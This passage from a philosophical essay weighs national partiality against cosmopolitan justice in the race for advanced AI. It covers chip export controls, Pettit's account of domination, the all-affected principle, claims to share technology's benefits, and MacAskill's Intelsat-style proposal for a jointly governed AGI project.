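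Even if all three premises are true, it follows only that people need a community that works well, not one that is ahead of others. A country with good hospitals, honest courts and the second-best AI in the world could still teach its citizens morality and hold them to it.

### Duties that come with relationships

Other philosophers start from relationships. *Families, Nations, and Strangers* (Scheffler 1994) uses the term "associative duties" for the special duties that people have to relatives, friends, compatriots and other associates because of the tie between them. In ordinary moral thinking, these duties are stronger than duties to strangers. I should give up more to help my brother than to help a stranger. If both need the same help and I can give it to only one, I should help my brother, sometimes even if the stranger's need is more urgent. Some people also think I may harm a stranger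 or violate his property rights to get my brother something he badly needs, although I could not do that for another stranger. Scheffler notes that this idea is more controversial. A state can put its own hospitals first without relying on this idea, but it seems to need something like it to justify stopping the sale.

Scheffler's lecture takes no side on whether associative duties are genuine, but he later defended them in *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*. He argues there that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly means treating the other person's needs as reasons to act that one would otherwise lack. So if we have good reason to value our relationships, we have good reason to accept the responsibilities that come with them. This argument is persuasive for friends, but it extends to compatriots only if people have good reason to value a tie to millions of others they will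 never meet.

The political philosopher David Miller argues in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* (2005) that an attachment can ground special duties if it has value in itself and does not rest on injustice, and that national attachments can meet both conditions. National identity also helps people pursue collective projects such as democratic deliberation and social justice. A public health service is one such project, so Miller's account easily covers the hospitals at home. But he also requires partiality to respect everyone's human rights and a duty of fair interaction. A state that stopped the sale would violate the first requirement if it left patients without care they had a right to, and perhaps the second if it exploited its control of the supply.

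Thomas Hurka asks in *The Justification of National Partiality* whether favouring one's nation is more like favouring one's family or one's race. According to Davis's (2021) summary in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, Hurka answers that a shared history of doing good or suffering evil together gives people reason to favour one another, and that this reason grows with the amount of interaction and of good. Compatriots who have paid for and worked in a health service for decades have such a history.

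Hurka applies the idea to harm as well. An attacker threatens a girl, and the only way to save her is to throw a grenade that will also kill an innocent bystander. Hurka thinks that a stranger may not throw it, but that her father may, even if it kills somewhat more than one bystander, as long as he isn't aiming at them. He extends this to compatriots in war. A state that blocked chips to keep them from a hostile army, and regretted the effect on hospitals, would resemble the father. But the grenade case doesn't support the state in the example, because that state blocks the chips in order to keep foreign hospitals behind, and so is aiming at the loss.

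Davis defends national partiality but limits its scope. If a plane crashes on a desert island, he argues, a survivor has no special reason to share scarce supplies with her compatriots first. If a naval ship arrives with room for only some of the survivors, its crew may take their own citizens, but the crew of a fishing boat from the same country should choose by need. The navy is different because, like a public health system, it is an institution that citizens share and maintain for one another. By this reasoning, a ministry of health has a reason to favour citizens that does not apply to a private AI company, which is more like the fishing boat unless it is doing the government's work.

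All these accounts face what Scheffler calls the distributive objection. Three people, A, B and C, at first owe each other the same. Then A and B join a group and owe each other more than they owe C, although C owes them as much as before. Membership already benefited A and B, and the extra duties they owe each other give them a further advantage. If the group is rich, C gains little by forming another group with other poor people, because the rich would still give priority to each other. The same complaint would arise if the countries with most of the world's compute favoured one another and told everyone else to form their own coalition.

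Scheffler thinks we are committed to both loyalty and equality and that the two really do conflict, so he doesn't think this objection simply defeats associative duties. In *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, Abizadeh and Gilabert (2008) deny that there is such a conflict. They accept that some relationships matter for their own sake, but argue that these relationships create special responsibilities only if they don't violate certain moral constraints, which come from the equal worth of persons. If they are right, national loyalty cannot entitle the rich state to wrong foreign patients, because a loyalty that demands this creates no duty.

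### What officials owe their citizens

Governments have a further reason to put citizens first, which does not depend on anybody's feelings. Ministers spend money that citizens had to pay and hold their powers on citizens' behalf. A trustee who manages an orphan's inheritance may not hand it to a needier child. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo applied this thinking to public money, writing that a state may "consult the welfare of its own citizens rather than that of aliens" (quoted in Goodin 1988, *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*). A stricter version of the argument holds that a state must put its own citizens first. For example, a health minister could give her own savings to foreign clinics, but not the hospital budget.

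But being a trustee doesn't settle what one may do to third parties. A trustee may not rob the neighbours to enlarge the inheritance, and citizens cannot give officials a right they never had themselves. Anyone defending a decision to stop the sale must first show that the citizens had a right to stop it. Citizens may also wish to be generous, and officials who send the foreign aid that voters asked for do not betray them. The argument doesn't cover the heads of AI companies either, since they hold no public office, so Anthropic needed another basis for telling the Senate that AI companies have a responsibility to put American national security first.

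### Goodin's assigned responsibilities

Goodin agrees that officials should normally look after their own citizens, but he thinks this special duty derives from a general duty to everyone. If hundreds of people on a beach all plunged in to save a drowning swimmer, they would get in each other's way and more people might drown. Appointing a lifeguard works better. Her special duty is everyone's general duty to rescue, assigned to one person. Similarly, hospital patients do better when each has a particular doctor than when every doctor divides their time among all the patients. Goodin thinks national boundaries work the same way, by giving each person a state with special responsibility for protecting them.

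On Goodin's account, partiality toward one's own country is compatible with impartial ethics only while the division of responsibility among states serves everyone. He compares states to lawyers. A lawyer may fight single-mindedly for her client if everyone has a lawyer, because the system then protects them all, but doing so is unfair to people who have none.

Some people have no state, and others have one that is unable or unwilling to protect them. Goodin argues that all states together are responsible for these people, just as a hospital's whole medical staff is responsible for a patient the hospital forgot to assign to a doctor. On his view, no particular state has to take in a given refugee, but it would be wrong for any state to press its own citizens' claims strongly to the disadvantage of people without an advocate. States that lack the resources to look after their people should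 get help or a larger share of resources. Goodin concludes that in the world as it is, putting compatriots first is often, "perhaps ordinarily", wrong.

In the hospital example, the rich state may fund its own hospitals first as long as the poorer country can provide for its patients. If the poorer country can't, the rich state shares a duty to help. Stopping the chip sale is worse than withholding that help, because the poorer government is buying the chips to do the job that the scheme gives it, and the rich state is obstructing that effort.

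Goodin's model also applies to Amodei's concern for people under autocratic rule. If their government oppresses them, they lack a willing protector, and outsiders acquire some responsibility for them. That responsibility could justify helping dissidents get around censorship, but it hardly justifies keeping medical AI from the country, since a government that jails its critics may still run decent hospitals, and the patients are among the people outsiders are supposed to protect.

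Miller objects, as Goodin reports, that it is wrong to put the badly off in charge of the badly off and the well off in charge of the well off. Goodin replies that this is a criticism of existing borders, and that his own model supports it. McMahan, in *The Limits of National Partiality*, raises a deeper objection to accounts of this type. He asks whether any parents could believe that their special duties to their children exist merely for administrative efficiency, and would lapse if another arrangement were better for children generally. The efficiency account does seem hopeless for parenthood, but the objection has less force against governments. A health ministry is an administrative arrangement, and handing its work to a body that could serve its patients better would not betray them.

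### Harming foreigners and failing to benefit them

Goodin points out that settled legal principles often require states to treat foreigners better than their own citizens, contrary to the common assumption that we owe compatriots better treatment in every respect. A state may conscript its own citizens but not foreigners, and it may dam a river to the disadvantage of farmers downstream only if they live within its borders. When he wrote, American law capped a civilian nuclear reactor operator's liability for an accident at $560 million, but international law would not have held Canadians to that cap if fallout from Detroit had reached Canada. Goodin treats such principles as a rough guide to common moral convictions. They suggest that states have weaker duties to benefit foreigners than to benefit citizens, but stricter duties not to harm foreigners.

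A good reason for this pattern is that citizens who bear the burdens of a national scheme usually share in its benefits, while foreigners who bear them do not. A government may tax its citizens for an AI programme that will eventually provide them with medical treatment, but a foreign patient who loses out so that the programme can stay ahead gets nothing in return.

Whether stopping the sale counts as harm depends on the baseline. Goodin suggests, in discussing a different case, that we ask how well off people would have been without our intervention. By that baseline, the rich state makes the patients worse off, because the sale would have gone ahead if it had not intervened. A defender could reply that a country which declines to sell its own products takes nothing from anyone. Goodin mentions withdrawing trade as a harm that people are normally free to do unless a contract forbids it.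 The reply is much weaker if the chips come from a company in a third country, because the state isn't withholding anything of its own. If the buyer were going to use the chips to prepare an attack, the state could appeal to self-defence, which doesn't depend on special duties to compatriots. How closely real chip controls resemble any of these cases depends on how they work and whom they affect.

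### America first and effective altruism

In politics, people often express this view without the philosophical argument for it. In July 2025, officials introducing the American AI Action Plan wrote that the United States and its allies had to win the AI race. A patriot could agree without asking whether everyone else would gain. Such statements are easily mixed with claims about the good of the world. MacIntyre notes that Robespierre declared the cause of France and the cause of the Rights of Man to be the same, and that Americans made their own version of this claim in the nineteenth century.

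Some nationalists single out effective altruism as the opposing view. In *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, Erwin, of the campaign group Americans for Tax Reform, contrasts it with President Trump's plan for more data centres, chip factories and power plants. He accuses effective altruists of using science-fiction fears to push for licensing and global agreements that would slow American companies down. He writes that their approach "would leave America weaker and China stronger".

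William Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, objects to impartial ethics itself. In the magazine Compact, he starts with the example of a father who values his daughter's smile more than a stranger's. He accuses effective altruists of treating that preference as an evolutionary defect, and says their utopia would mean dissolving America in the name of humanity. He wants Congress to require disclosure of the networks that fund AI labs, and he wants AI companies to certify that systems sold to the government will carry out lawful orders without an engineer's veto. He writes that those systems must serve the American people and "not some present or future humanity".

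An effective altruist has good answers to much of this. Effective altruism, as MacAskill defines it, does not ask the father to love a stranger's daughter as much as his own. Effective altruists generally don't want China to win, either. Anthropic, which Thibeau describes as founded on effective altruist principles, argues for an American lead. Those who want to slow AI development because it might kill everyone are worried about Americans too. Erwin thinks that danger is imaginary, so much of his disagreement with them is about how likely a disaster is, and they could disagree about that even if they all cared only about Americans.

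The inference from duties to one's daughter to duties to one's nation is also open to question. A writer at Econlib, who calls himself a family man and a staunch opponent of nationalism, argues that evolution has made favouring one's family an ineradicable part of human nature, while nationalism is falsely presented as equally fundamental. This doesn't show that family loyalty is right, but it does count against treating the two as one instinct. McMahan thinks nationality closely resembles neither family nor race and has to be judged on its own terms.

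Thibeau's own proposals show how hard it is to serve only one nation. He wants the government to favour open-weight models so that the United States never depends on a few laboratories, but anyone can download and run these models, including people in China.

### What an impartialist can accept

An impartial welfare maximiser can accept much of the case for special duties. She can adopt Goodin's scheme and the strict rules against harming foreigners. She can expect officials to act as trustees for their citizens, since a government that neglected its own hospitals to manage those of other countries would probably run both badly. She can even welcome some national feeling. McMahan reports the argument that large, impersonal societies need it to motivate the cooperation and sacrifice that a decent standard of living depends on.

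He also distinguishes impartiality in a principle's form from impartiality in the actions it requires. The principle that everyone should be loyal to their own nation is impartial in form, because it favours no particular nation, but it requires each person to favour some people over others. Applied to AI, it gives officials in Beijing and Washington the same duty to their own citizens. It therefore cannot show that an American lead would be better than a Chinese one, and any reason it gives one government to race applies equally to the other.

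The remaining conflict is over duties that don't derive from anyone's overall good. Consequentialism judges acts by their results, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, it cannot accommodate these duties because they give different people different aims. Moderate cosmopolitans can recognise such duties as long as fulfilling them doesn't violate anyone's rights.

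Suppose a patriot counts each compatriot's life as much as five foreigners' lives, and a policy would save 1,000 lives at home but lead to deaths abroad. If fewer than 1,000 foreigners would die, the patriot and an impartialist could both accept the policy. If more than 5,000 would die, both would reject it. Between those figures, only the patriot could accept it. The father in Hurka's example has a ratio of this kind, though Hurka doesn't specify the number.

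Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population. An American who gave each compatriot five times the weight of a foreigner would still give foreigners more than four-fifths of the total weight, so she would have to consider how an AI policy affects the rest of the world. She could ignore those effects only if she gave foreigners almost no weight.

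## The case that seeking advantage wrongs people outside the bloc

Many cosmopolitans think a policy can wrong foreigners even if it gives their interests enough weight and leaves them better off. Suppose that in 2035 Zambia's clinics, tax office and power grid run on AI models in American data centres. The models are cheap and good, and fewer Zambian children die than ever before. But nobody in Zambia had a say in how the models would work, and the American government could have them switched off at any time, though it has no wish to.

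### Why more welfare may not be enough

Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher whose 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* helped to inspire effective altruism, holds that everyone's suffering counts equally, wherever they live. But for a utilitarian, political rights matter because of what they do for people's lives. A utilitarian would object to the Zambian arrangement only if some feasible alternative would do more good, allowing for the chance that a later president would abuse the arrangement.

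Caney (2009), in *Cosmopolitanism and Justice*, argues that we owe justice to people because they are human beings, with an interest in autonomy as well as well-being. He contrasts this with the view that duties of distributive justice hold only among people who share a dense scheme of trade and institutions. On that view, a bloc could reduce its duties to people in China by ending its trade with China, whereas on Caney's view those duties would remain.

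Thomas Pogge's chapter *Cosmopolitanism* describes a "monistic" form of cosmopolitanism, which judges everything, from constitutions to private conduct, by how well the world goes. Singer's utilitarianism is one example. Pogge also sketches an alternative that judges institutions by how fully they secure everyone's human rights. It may give more weight to deprivation that institutions require or authorise than to deprivation they merely fail to prevent. A chip rule that kept AI out of a hospital could then count as worse than poverty that kept it out. Pogge points out that someone can demand impartiality in the design of institutions without demanding it in the rest of life. An American official could put American hospitals first in her budget, but she would have to be impartial when helping to write the world's rules on who may buy chips.

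Pogge and Singer also disagree about why the rich owe the poor anything. Singer thinks we should prevent suffering, whoever caused it, if the sacrifice is small enough. Pogge, as Caney explains, relies on a duty not to harm, which forbids people from upholding institutions that foreseeably and avoidably leave human rights unfulfilled. The effects of chip controls on foreign hospitals are foreseeable. Whether they are avoidable depends on whether a narrower rule would protect the bloc equally well. Caney worries that a duty not to harm may leave some poverty unaddressed, because some of it has local causes, such as corrupt rulers or malaria.

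In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum lists capabilities that every person is entitled to, including bodily health and effective participation in the political choices that govern her life. More of one does not make up for too little of another. By that standard, better clinics could not compensate Zambians for losing control over what governs them.

### A say for the people affected

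The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates this with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some places get milder weather and others get worse storms. The American authorities do nothing, and the countries that are harmed have no democratic way to object, so they send spies and, in one case, soldiers. The development of very powerful AI is similar, because a few people in one country make decisions that affect everybody.

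A narrower rule, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to everyone under a government's authority. It would cover a Taiwanese chipmaker that has to obey an American ban on supplying certain Chinese customers. It probably wouldn't cover a Chinese hospital that cannot buy the chips, because nobody has ordered the hospital to do anything. Yet the hospital's patients may lose more than the chipmaker does. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius 2024) finds serious difficulties in even the best version of the all-subjected principle, and suggests treating it as part of the all-affected principle.

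The all-affected principle, however, is hard to limit. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who gave it its modern form, recalled a Latin American friend's half-serious proposal that his people should take part in American elections because the results affected them so much. Goodin would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might possibly affect them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, argues that only this expansive reading is coherent, and that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of deciding who belongs in a democratic unit. The paper also argues that if people get a say because of their interests, it is not obvious that everyone's say should be equal. Taken literally, the principle would put every important decision at an AI company to a vote of all humanity, with some votes counting for more than others.

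But Fung and Gray count more than voting as a say. They include the right to speak in a public forum such as the United Nations, and rules that oblige decision-makers to review how their choices affect other people. They also suggest using the principle to identify decisions that should be investigated, namely those that damage the important interests of people who have no way to influence them. This modest version requires things that Amodei's coalition could do, such as publishing an assessment of each chip rule's effects abroad and letting other countries contest it.

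In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that Global Majority countries should help to originate the rules on AI instead of signing agreements that others have drafted. They use the term for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced economic and racial marginalisation. By July 2025 sixteen countries had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international agreement on the subject. None was from the Global Majority, although Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had taken part in the negotiations.

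It matters who drafts the rules because priorities differ. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by level of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. The African Union's 2024 strategy instead classifies risks by the kind of harm, including environmental damage and threats to African values. In April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed their own AI declaration, which proposed a $60 billion fund.

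Amodei's coalition would follow the pattern that Okolo and Raji criticise, in which the founders set standards that later members have to meet. The founders could remedy this fairly easily by inviting Brazil or Ghana to help draft the standards. Such countries would find it harder to gain influence over frontier AI itself. None of the initiatives that Okolo and Raji describe would let the African Union stop the US government from blocking a chip sale.

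Defenders of the bloc can reply that an autocracy does not represent its people, so a seat for Beijing would give a say to the CCP but not to a farmer in Gansu. This reply is sound because the principle assigns influence to people, and the same reply applies to several African governments. But it does not justify ignoring Brazil or Ghana, whose voters choose their governments. The farmer still has a claim too, because her lack of a say in Beijing does not justify denying her one in Washington.

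### Power that nobody outside can check

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that having to count on someone's goodwill is itself a loss of freedom. On this view, Zambia's ministers would lose freedom by settling for a weak say, even if they could count on American goodwill. Pettit argues in *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016) that a person is dominated in making a choice to the extent that someone else can intentionally interfere with it without her permission or control, whether or not they ever do. People under a kindly colonial governor may have fair courts and be safe from one another, but they are not free, because he could start treating them badly whenever he liked.

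Pettit extends this account of domination to relations between countries. Citizens may control their own government and still be dominated from outside if a stronger state can remove that government's options, attach penalties to them, or deceive and manipulate it. He thinks the domination of a state is bad because of its effect on citizens, not in itself. If the United States can steer the Zambian government, Zambian voters no longer fully control it, and the United States has power over them through their own institutions.

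By his test, peoples are free in relation to one another if their representatives can speak frankly, with none having to plead and none entitled to command. A Zambian ambassador whose country's power grid depended on American servers would think hard before voting against the United States at the United Nations, even if nobody threatened her.

Pettit's account does not condemn everything a bloc might do. States can accept constraints by treaty without being dominated, and no people is entitled to attack others. So keeping chips from an army preparing an invasion need not violate any freedom its country can claim. But robust military superiority would give the bloc power over every other country, including those that threaten nobody. They would have a complaint even if the bloc never used that power.

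Pettit accepts much of the reply about autocracies. He holds that every people has a claim against outside domination, but that a state can make this claim on its own behalf only if it represents its people. He thinks it would be "madness" to treat the independence of an oppressive state as an ideal, since that could license murder inside its borders. Some outside control over such a state may deserve applause, in his view. If so, the bloc could hold power over the Chinese government without wronging that government.

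In *The Domination of States*, Gädeke (2016) objects that whoever dominates an oppressive state also dominates its people, at least in their power to establish their own political order. If Chinese citizens overthrew the CCP, for example, they would have to build their new republic under a coalition that could veto it. Gädeke also denies that outsiders can justify domination by the good it does for individuals. Domination is a continuing relationship, not a series of separate acts, so someone who rescues you from a cruel master but keeps the same power over you becomes your new master.

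She seems right that the Chinese people would lose something, but the loss need not always be decisive. A distant coalition that mostly left them alone might dominate them far less than a police state that reads their messages. So the reply about autocracies has some force against Pettit's argument in the case of China, but none in the case of Zambia or India.

People outside a powerful country also have different reasons to fear it than people living inside it. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, published in the left-wing American magazine *Current Affairs* as a reply to Amodei's January 2026 essay, argues that "authoritarian" describes how a country is run at home, while foreigners need to know whether it is aggressive. It considers the United States far more aggressive than China, citing the wars after 2001, the kidnapping of Venezuela's president and threats to seize Greenland.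 It criticises Amodei for never mentioning the United Nations and warns that two armed blocs could end up in a world war.

The distinction is useful, because elections gave Americans some control over the decision to invade Iraq and gave Iraqis none. But Current Affairs then says it is unclear why the United States should fear repression inside China. That may be a fair question about American security, but a cosmopolitan cares about people in Chengdu for their own sake. The magazine also calls China a far more trustworthy power, without discussing its 1979 invasion of Vietnam or its militarised islands in the South China Sea. On Pettit's account, trustworthiness would not be enough, because Zambians whose power grid depended on China would be no freer if China behaved well.

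A Chinese lead would therefore be wrong under the same principles, and probably more seriously wrong, because it would leave Chinese citizens as well as foreigners with no control over the leading power, whereas voters in a democratic bloc would keep some. This is a good answer to anyone who objects only to American supremacy, but it does not show that American supremacy is permissible, since both leads could wrong outsiders.

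Republicans in Pettit's sense would prefer a world in which nobody had that much power, but they disagree about how to achieve it. In *Republican International Relations*, Wood argues that states cannot secure freedom by balancing one another's power, and that we must work towards a global state. Pettit expects separate states to continue and wants an international order that restrains them. In *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty*, Pogge (1992) proposes dispersing authority among nested units of government. Joint control of advanced AI would be a more limited way to reduce any one country's power.

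Defenders of the bloc may answer that these are rules for an ideal world, and that if one power will dominate in any case, the only choice is which one. Pettit admits that his ideals are relatively utopian, but they may still apply to whoever wins. As Fung and Gray put it, a democrat who expects kings to rule for a long time can still ask what kings owe their subjects. Someone who expected one power to dominate could likewise accept a democratic lead as the lesser wrong and then insist on limits to it. Such limits might let Zambia run copies of the models on its own servers, where Washington could not switch them off, or enforce its contracts in a court outside the United States.

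If the prediction is true, the reply succeeds against a flat prohibition on leading, but it doesn't excuse a leader who refuses limits. The prediction also deserves some suspicion when it comes from people who expect their own side to dominate.

### A coalition with no outsiders

Amodei could also say that nobody has to remain outside the bloc, since he hopes the whole world will eventually join. Pogge argues that philosophers misread Kant, whom they often cite against world government. The passage they rely on concerns a universal monarchy created by one power that has overruled the rest. Kant expressed no such reservations about a world republic formed by a peaceful merger, and in principle he preferred it to a league of sovereign states.

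If Zambia could join Amodei's coalition, help to amend its rules, vote on how members used their most powerful AI and leave without ruin, its openness would largely answer both the demand for a say and Pettit's worry about domination. If new members only received chips and protection, they would still be dependants, though better treated. Amodei's principle that each country keeps full authority over its own affairs would protect Zambia from interference at home, but it seems to leave the American government free to decide alone what American models do.

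Amodei wants to make staying outside the coalition less and less attractive. Pettit counts attaching a penalty to an option as interference, so a country that joined to escape penalties would not have joined entirely freely. This objection would be weaker if the coalition offered only benefits that outsiders had no claim to.

The Beijing philosopher Zhao Tingyang also hopes for an order with no outsiders. Since 2005 he has developed a theory of *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", from the practice of the Zhou dynasty, which came to power in the eleventh century BC. Zhao thinks that Western political theory takes the individual or the nation state as its basic unit and so always leaves somebody outside as a potential enemy. He starts from the world as a whole, in which no one is foreign, and looks for institutions under which each party gains only if the others gain too. His theory is universalist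 like Pogge's, but it treats relationships and coexistence as fundamental rather than the individual human being.

The political scientist William Callahan argued in 2008 that Zhao's theory could justify a new hegemony that updates the hierarchy of imperial China for the present century. The Zhou order had a centre, and it may be hard to reconcile a right to stay out with a theory that places everyone inside the order. Zhao presents *tianxia* as an order that attracts members rather than conquering them, which is close to what Amodei hopes for his coalition. In both cases, it matters whether the members could overrule the centre.

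### Foreign populations as means

Kant also held that we must never treat people merely as means. Nussbaum applies a similar idea to politics, arguing that each person is an end and that no one is a mere tool for the ends of others. These principles do not rule out every policy that harms foreigners. Suppose a chip rule aimed at a weapons programme also leaves some hospitals short of chips. The patients suffer, but the bloc isn't using them, because the rule would work just as well if the hospitals found another supplier.

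Amodei's 2024 essay proposes that a coalition withhold the benefits of AI from countries until they join. If people in the excluded countries managed perfectly well without those benefits, their governments would face much less pressure to join. So the plan relies partly on those people being worse off, and in that sense it uses them.

The fact that an autocracy does not speak for its people strengthens this objection. The less control people have over their government, the less reason there is to make them suffer for its choices, and their hardship may not change its policy anyway. Even if a Chinese lead would be worse for everyone, that would not by itself entitle anyone to use a patient in Chengdu as leverage. Opening the coalition to other countries would not solve the problem, because patients cannot join unless their government does.

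Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including AI. The bloc's best defence is that it takes nothing from people outside it and only declines to share what it has made, but this defence assumes that they have no such claim. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so the argument applies to his own employer.

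The argument begins with the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. The family kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect its business, while women and babies it could have saved died. In 1959, Volvo did the opposite, letting other manufacturers use its patent on the three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

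Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments for their claim:

- People often need technology to secure basic human rights such as health and education.
- Those who can do something extraordinarily good at little cost to themselves ought to do it.
- It is unfair that birthplace decides so much. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country.
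- Inventors depend on knowledge that people everywhere have built up over centuries, and on the present work of miners, teachers and many others.
- The rules of the world economy are unjust, and those who benefit from them have a duty to help put that right.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that no single argument is enough. The argument from human rights applies only until people's basic needs are met, and sceptics may doubt that sharing a very expensive technology costs its makers little. The argument from shared knowledge best answers the bloc's defence, because if people outside the bloc helped to make AI possible, the bloc cannot treat it as entirely its own to withhold. But it isn't obvious that a young child or a fisher on a remote island has contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can measure each person's contribution, so the practical solution is to ensure everyone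 benefits.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject a right to exclusive benefit, but their claim is compatible with a lead in AI. They keep it separate from the question of who should govern technology, and mention domination only as a further consideration that might support their claim. On their view, inventors may earn more than other people, and governments may restrict dangerous knowledge as long as people can still benefit through safe tools and services. They also hold that authoritarian states should not get AI for wider surveillance.

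A bloc could therefore stay ahead and still honour the claim by making the benefits available to people whose governments had refused to join. Amodei's idea of renting out safe uses of AI to people in China would partly do this. Anthropic's later ban on companies with Chinese majority owners does the opposite, since it excludes even a maker of cancer drugs.

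## The case for shared control of advanced AI

A bloc that shared the benefits of AI with everyone would still decide alone what the most powerful systems did. Some effective altruist researchers want control to be shared too. They agree with Amodei that autocracies must not dominate the world through AI, but they also want to prevent any single democracy from doing so.

### No single winner

William MacAskill, whose definition of effective altruism counts everyone's well-being equally, now works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence. In his August 2025 Forethought essay, *How to Make the Future Better*, he suggests stopping autocracies from becoming hegemonic by removing unnecessary rules that slow AI development in democracies, guarding models against theft, and using targeted export controls. Amodei would agree with most of that. But MacAskill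 says we should also stop any single country from becoming hegemonic, because "even democratic countries could well become autocratic" once they no longer need human workers or soldiers. He presents all these measures as possibilities that need more research, and warns that some could feed an arms race.

Like Amodei, he values a lead because it would leave time to slow down. He thinks that time would matter during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities leap ahead within months or a few years. But a country or coalition with such a lead might also end up with more power than anyone has ever had, so MacAskill considers only three kinds of leadership promising:

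- One country leads, but power within it is spread out, for example among several companies, with strong protections against anyone seizing control.
- A coalition of democracies leads, with power balanced among its members.
- The whole world develops advanced AI together.

An American lead could qualify under the first option, so MacAskill isn't against leading as such.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he also argued for spreading power because any single actor probably has the wrong moral views, even after reflection, and people with total power rarely hear the disagreement that might correct them. Someone who accepts this argument should be wary of a single winner, even one who shares their values.

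### Eighty per cent of the pie

MacAskill argues that sharing would be in the interest of even a country that expects to win, because the gains from superintelligence would be so large. He compares a guaranteed 80 per cent of a very large pie with an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. Both give the same amount of pie on average, so the guaranteed share is better only if returns diminish, meaning that the first slices matter more than the last.

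Suppose winning everything would make a country 1,000 times richer, losing would leave it as it is, and every tenfold increase in wealth is worth one point to it. Winning everything is then worth 3 points, and an 80 per cent chance of winning is worth 2.4. A guaranteed 80 per cent of the prize makes the country about 800 times richer, which is worth 2.9 points. Any guaranteed share above roughly a quarter beats the gamble. The rival's 20 per cent chance is worth only 0.6 points, the same as becoming about four times richer. So the two countries together need only about a quarter of the prize to do as well as they would expect to by racing, and they can divide the rest however they like.

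MacAskill's argument appeals to American self-interest, but it is stronger for an impartial person. If the two countries have equal populations and we add up their points, a winner-takes-all contest gives a total of 3 points whoever wins, while an 80–20 split gives 5.2.

But not every government has diminishing returns. If each extra unit of wealth or power is worth as much as the last, the certain share and the gamble are equally good, and a deal gains nothing unless racing itself destroys value. Suppose the race has a 10 per cent chance of destroying everything. Out of a prize of 100, the leader could then expect 72 from racing and the rival 18, so cooperating would give them another 10 to share.

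The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that many actors also have positional preferences: they care about how they rank against others. An 80–20 split puts the leader 60 points ahead. The gamble puts it 100 points ahead four times in five and 100 behind once in five, so its average lead is also 60. A government that cared only about its lead over others would therefore gain nothing by sharing, however large the total benefits.

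Even if both sides want a deal, they have to trust that it will be kept. In MacAskill's version, the United States would promise to share power and benefits after building superintelligence and to respect Chinese sovereignty. In return, China would let the United States build it alone. Inspectors would track compute, and perhaps AI researchers, to check for cheating. This deal would be hard to trust because China would have to hold back first, while the United States would have to keep its promise only later, when it was at its strongest and nobody could force it to.

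Diminishing returns also give the United States a little less reason to break its promise. In the example, it would gain only a tenth of a point by taking China's share after winning. But a later president might care more about supremacy than the one who signed, so China would want a stronger guarantee than American goodwill.

### The satellite precedent

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar offer Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network, as a model for a joint AI project. In the early 1960s the United States was far enough ahead to build such a network alone. It chose a joint project largely to win over developing countries in the Cold War. The likely alternative was a network owned by the telephone company AT&T, which would have served mainly rich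 countries.

In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Votes depended on how much each member was expected to use the system, so the United States started with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below half. But fourteen kinds of decision required 12.5 per cent beyond the American share, which meant winning some European votes. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for some of those decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so with their support the United States could then approve a launch without Europe.

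The other members of Intelsat accepted American control at first in return for a promise to renegotiate. The definitive agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and began to take management away from the American company that had run the system. Intelsat had covered the globe by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. A Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started in 1971 and stayed small.

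Intelsat also benefited countries that had no part in designing it. When competition forced it to lower its prices in rich countries, its rules against price discrimination meant it had to lower them in poor countries too. Yet the United States had kept developing countries out of the first negotiations, partly because it expected them to demand one vote per country.

The comparison between satellites and AI looks weakest for the interim period. The United States could give up control of satellites after nine years because the decisions it cared about most came early. If superintelligence arrived under interim terms, the leading member might become too powerful for anyone to renegotiate with. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the United States would be less willing to make such a trade if it expected its dominance to grow. They also leave open whether anything could hold a member to its promises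 once it had a decisive strategic advantage.

### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, turns the precedent into a plan with a draft treaty. The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the supply of chips. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project unless it gave them permission. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, using training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise manage. MacAskill admits that this would bring AGI sooner, but he would accept that in exchange for a lead large enough to let the project pause and resume development.

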